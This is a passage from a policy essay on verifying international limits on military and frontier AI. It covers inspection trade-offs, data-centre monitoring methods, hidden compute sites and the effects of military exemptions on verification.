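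The reply doesn't work for use limits, because a buyer can break them with a safe model. Companies can refuse to sell for such purposes, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models and later lifted the bans. Agencies can also drop a supplier that resists. NSPM-11 orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including its ban on suppliers disabling systems in use.

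For system limits, the protection fails if the government changes the model so much that the company's tests no longer apply, if a company trains a separate model that only the government can buy, or if a state laboratory trains its own. The Pentagon's planned training core would make a state-trained model more likely. A government could also get around the rule by stealing or copying a foreign company's model, though the copy would at least start out with whatever safeguards the developer had built in.

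An American laboratory that wanted a frontier model today would almost certainly start with a commercial one, which a red line on companies could already have shaped. If Congress pays for the training core, such a laboratory could be training its own models within a few years. An exemption that seemed fairly harmless when states signed it would then cover a developer that did not exist at the time.

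## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

A government that trained its own frontier models would be much harder to check than a company. Companies advertise their models and need public permits for many of their data centres. A military laboratory may hide its work, staff and location. An inspector looking there for forbidden AI could also learn about weapons and war plans.

### Why states refuse inspections

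A common explanation for the failure of arms control is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival look. The trouble is what else the rival would see. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One state could arm in secret, and its rival could respond by arming too or by attacking. Both would save money if they agreed that the first state would not arm.
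2. The agreement holds only if the rival is likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
3. If spies and satellites can detect enough, the two can agree without inspections.
4. Otherwise the first state has to give its rival access. More access makes cheating easier to detect, but also shows the rival how to fight the state more effectively.
5. Access must therefore stay below the level at which the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.
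6. If no level of access satisfies both conditions, there is no agreement.

A simplified example shows how much detection the second step requires. Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding this year, and success is worth 50. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the state, which loses that value if the programme succeeds and becomes obvious, or if inspectors find it first. If inspectors find an unfinished programme with probability *d*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches one third.

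If success is worth 100 instead, *d* has to reach 89 percent. If a military base could safely allow only enough access for a 50 percent chance of detection, an agreement would be possible in the first case but not in the second, which is the position of a government that expects frontier AI to decide wars.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, however tempting the weapon. The chance of an agreement therefore depends on which other secrets are kept at the inspected site. A civilian firm's factory has few secrets that matter in a war, but a weapons plant or military base has many.

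Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit their theory well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Because Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, the cases don't show how often the trade-off is decisive. Their model also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms, which is optimistic for AI because a permitted computation can look much like a forbidden one.

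### What an inspector would need to know

Many limits on AI systems themselves apply while a developer is building a model. Building a frontier model requires thousands of chips, a large power supply and several months. Compliance with limits on how AI is used depends on what people and machines do later, often in a few seconds and in secret.

| Limit | What outsiders can see | What they can learn only with access |
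|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of a training run | Large data centres, power lines, chip purchases | What the chips computed |
| No self-copying without permission | That someone may be training a large model | How the model behaves in tests |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | The weapon, but not its software | Its design, its software and records of attacks |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Command procedures and software |

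The second row shows that limits on systems are easier to check only up to a point. Power use can reveal a training run but not whether the resulting model would copy itself. Someone still has to test the model, and retest it if the military retrains it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on computations in data centres but could do so after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only "limited" verification even then. A state could show inspectors that a weapon's AI has no connection to the trigger, but this would reveal much of the weapon's design. It could also show that it had installed an approved model, but it could then replace the software the next day. Weapons could also keep tamper-evident records for a neutral body to examine after the war. These would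 help to establish blame but come too late to reassure an enemy.

Some uses are hard to judge even with full access. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find flaws in a computer network may look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. An inspector would have to know who made the request and why, and a military cyber command would be unlikely to tell a rival that.

### Checking a declared data centre

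Most proposals start with states declaring their large data centres. Inspectors then have to check what the chips there are doing without seeing the models or data. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this:

1. During a computation, the site produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. The state later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
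3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, and then test whether the computation followed the rules.
4. The inspectors receive only the results, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

To check everyday use of a model, inspectors could pick a random sample of computations after the site has produced its codes. If one computation in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation.

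A state could still run a forbidden job and leave it out of its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that inspectors use power meters and other sensors to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. Three of them rely on people instead of devices: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

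The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, intelligence, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Available now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state |
| Cameras and joint control of data centre entrances | Ordinary equipment; needs agreement on access |
| Security features inside chips | Built into some leading chips, but not yet secure enough against a state |
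| Automated detection of data centres in satellite images | Prototype, tested on a small sample |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Proposed; suitable equipment still has to be designed or identified |
| Rerunning declared work and comparing it with sensor readings | Proposed; several technical problems unsolved |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed; not built |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Harack and colleagues think developers could build some monitoring devices in several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still described solutions for monitoring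 known sites as unfinished.

Declaring a site can also put it in danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Such attacks give militaries a good reason not to tell rivals where the data centres they use are located.

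Harack and colleagues suggest a way to keep data centre locations secret, though they call it highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal a small data centre inside a shipping container, and the army would then take it wherever it liked. The container would keep sending signals to show that nobody had opened it or broken the rules. But a rival might set off a small earth tremor and locate the container from the timing of its sensor readings. Every broken chip would also mean another inspection or a loss of capacity. The idea would suit an army running finished models better than one training a frontier model.

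### Finding a secret site

Tracking new chips is probably the easier part of preventing secret sites, because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which customer is using it. Epoch AI concedes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data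 centre may not show who uses it.

How easily outsiders can find a site depends mainly on its size. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with a rough calculation of what each site could train, assuming its chips run at 40 percent of maximum speed.

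| H100s or equivalent | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for a leading model of mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hardly detectable | Hardly detectable | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to detect | Harder still | 1 month | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Detectable | Hard to hide, but possible | 7 hours | 5 months |

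Outside monitoring could therefore verify compliance with a limit on the largest training runs much more reliably than with the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. An army with a hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit in three days but would need four years to train a leading mid-2025 model. But this advantage won't last. If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, in three years the same site could train an equally capable model in under two months.

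The estimate that outsiders can usually find sites above 10 megawatts rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which software found every site above that size in the sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also spread its training over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread out in this way will eventually work almost as well as training in one place. Outside monitoring is weakest against an army that only retrains a model it has bought or stolen.

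States could also try to hide data centers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100 chips under the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work roughly every three hours. At the same rate per chip, failures would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 about every half hour, and technicians couldn't walk in to fix them. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and sites disguised as ordinary industry are more likely. Armed forces could use either more easily than a company could, because they already have plenty of guarded land and underground space.

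### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The inspected state can't refuse, but it may manage the inspectors' access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they pick at random. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

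Managed access suits chemical inspections because a sample can show whether a banned chemical is present without revealing what else goes on at the base. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a sample. An army can cover its computers to protect its secrets while inspectors search for nerve agent, but inspectors searching for a forbidden model would need to examine the computers themselves.

Inspectors may also get in too late. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Chemical traces may survive that long, but an army could move or delete a model much sooner. An AI agreement would therefore need tamper-evident records from before the inspection as well as a right to visit. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed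 access would work at a military base where the state was hiding something.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, applies managed access to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would declare training runs above a set size, and a joint body would request managed access when the records looked suspicious. Daley wants the monitoring system to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability", and isn't sure it can work against a hostile state.

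Daley worries that better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI tools could work out a rival's military plans by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival would then share less, which would increase doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying again. He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

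Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think an army might one day prove compliance while revealing nothing else, not even where its computers are. Daley is probably right that some information will always leak, but under Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement is still possible as long as the leaked information is worth less to the rival than the agreement. Engineers can test how much a working system would leak, and Daley wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start such tests before negotiating positions become fixed.

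Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) put more emphasis on the developers in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in Arms Control Today. They argue that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations, and want governments, companies and experts to shape the technology together before today's choices constrain later ones. Both articles favour acting early, but Daley starts with a bargain between rival governments and asks what each must reveal, while Shaw and colleagues stress decisions about how to design and release models.

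The approach of Shaw and colleagues may well be quicker for companies, since a laboratory can change its design without waiting for a treaty. It is harder to apply to a military laboratory that never releases anything and answers only to its own government. For such a laboratory, it is difficult to avoid Daley's question about what a rival would have to see.

### Whether an exemption would simplify inspections

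Exempting military sites would avoid the inspections that states are most likely to refuse. Inspectors could then concentrate on commercial data centres, which hold fewer military secrets. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections are less risky.

But the exemption would make it harder to interpret what inspectors found elsewhere. If military sites are exempt and secret, a newly discovered data centre could be a lawful army project or a company's forbidden one, and the government could always say it was the army's. Other states would have reason to suspect every undeclared site but could rarely prove a violation.

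A secret military sector would also undermine chip counting. Harack and colleagues note that the more computing power inspectors can account for, the less remains for hidden work. Counting stops being useful if an army may lawfully hold any number of uncounted chips.

States could exempt military sites from inspection but still count the chips they hold. Each government would declare how many chips its military had, without saying where they were or what they were used for, and inspectors at chip factories would record each new delivery to the military. If the total were 20,000 H100s, other states would know that the military would need about two years to train a leading mid-2025 model with them. They would not know whether it was retraining an existing model to attack power grids. The military might dislike revealing how many chips it has, but an inspection would expose much more.

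An exemption based on use would be the worst design for verification, because it could create secret areas inside civilian data centres. American agencies already run classified work on commercial companies' machines, so a company could turn inspectors away from any rack it said was doing military work. Checking that claim from outside would be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it "structurally very difficult" to verify the intended use of exported chips inside China, even though buyers have to identify their users. Inspectors would face the same problem in every country that used the exemption, including in data centres they could have checked fully if the military work were done elsewhere.
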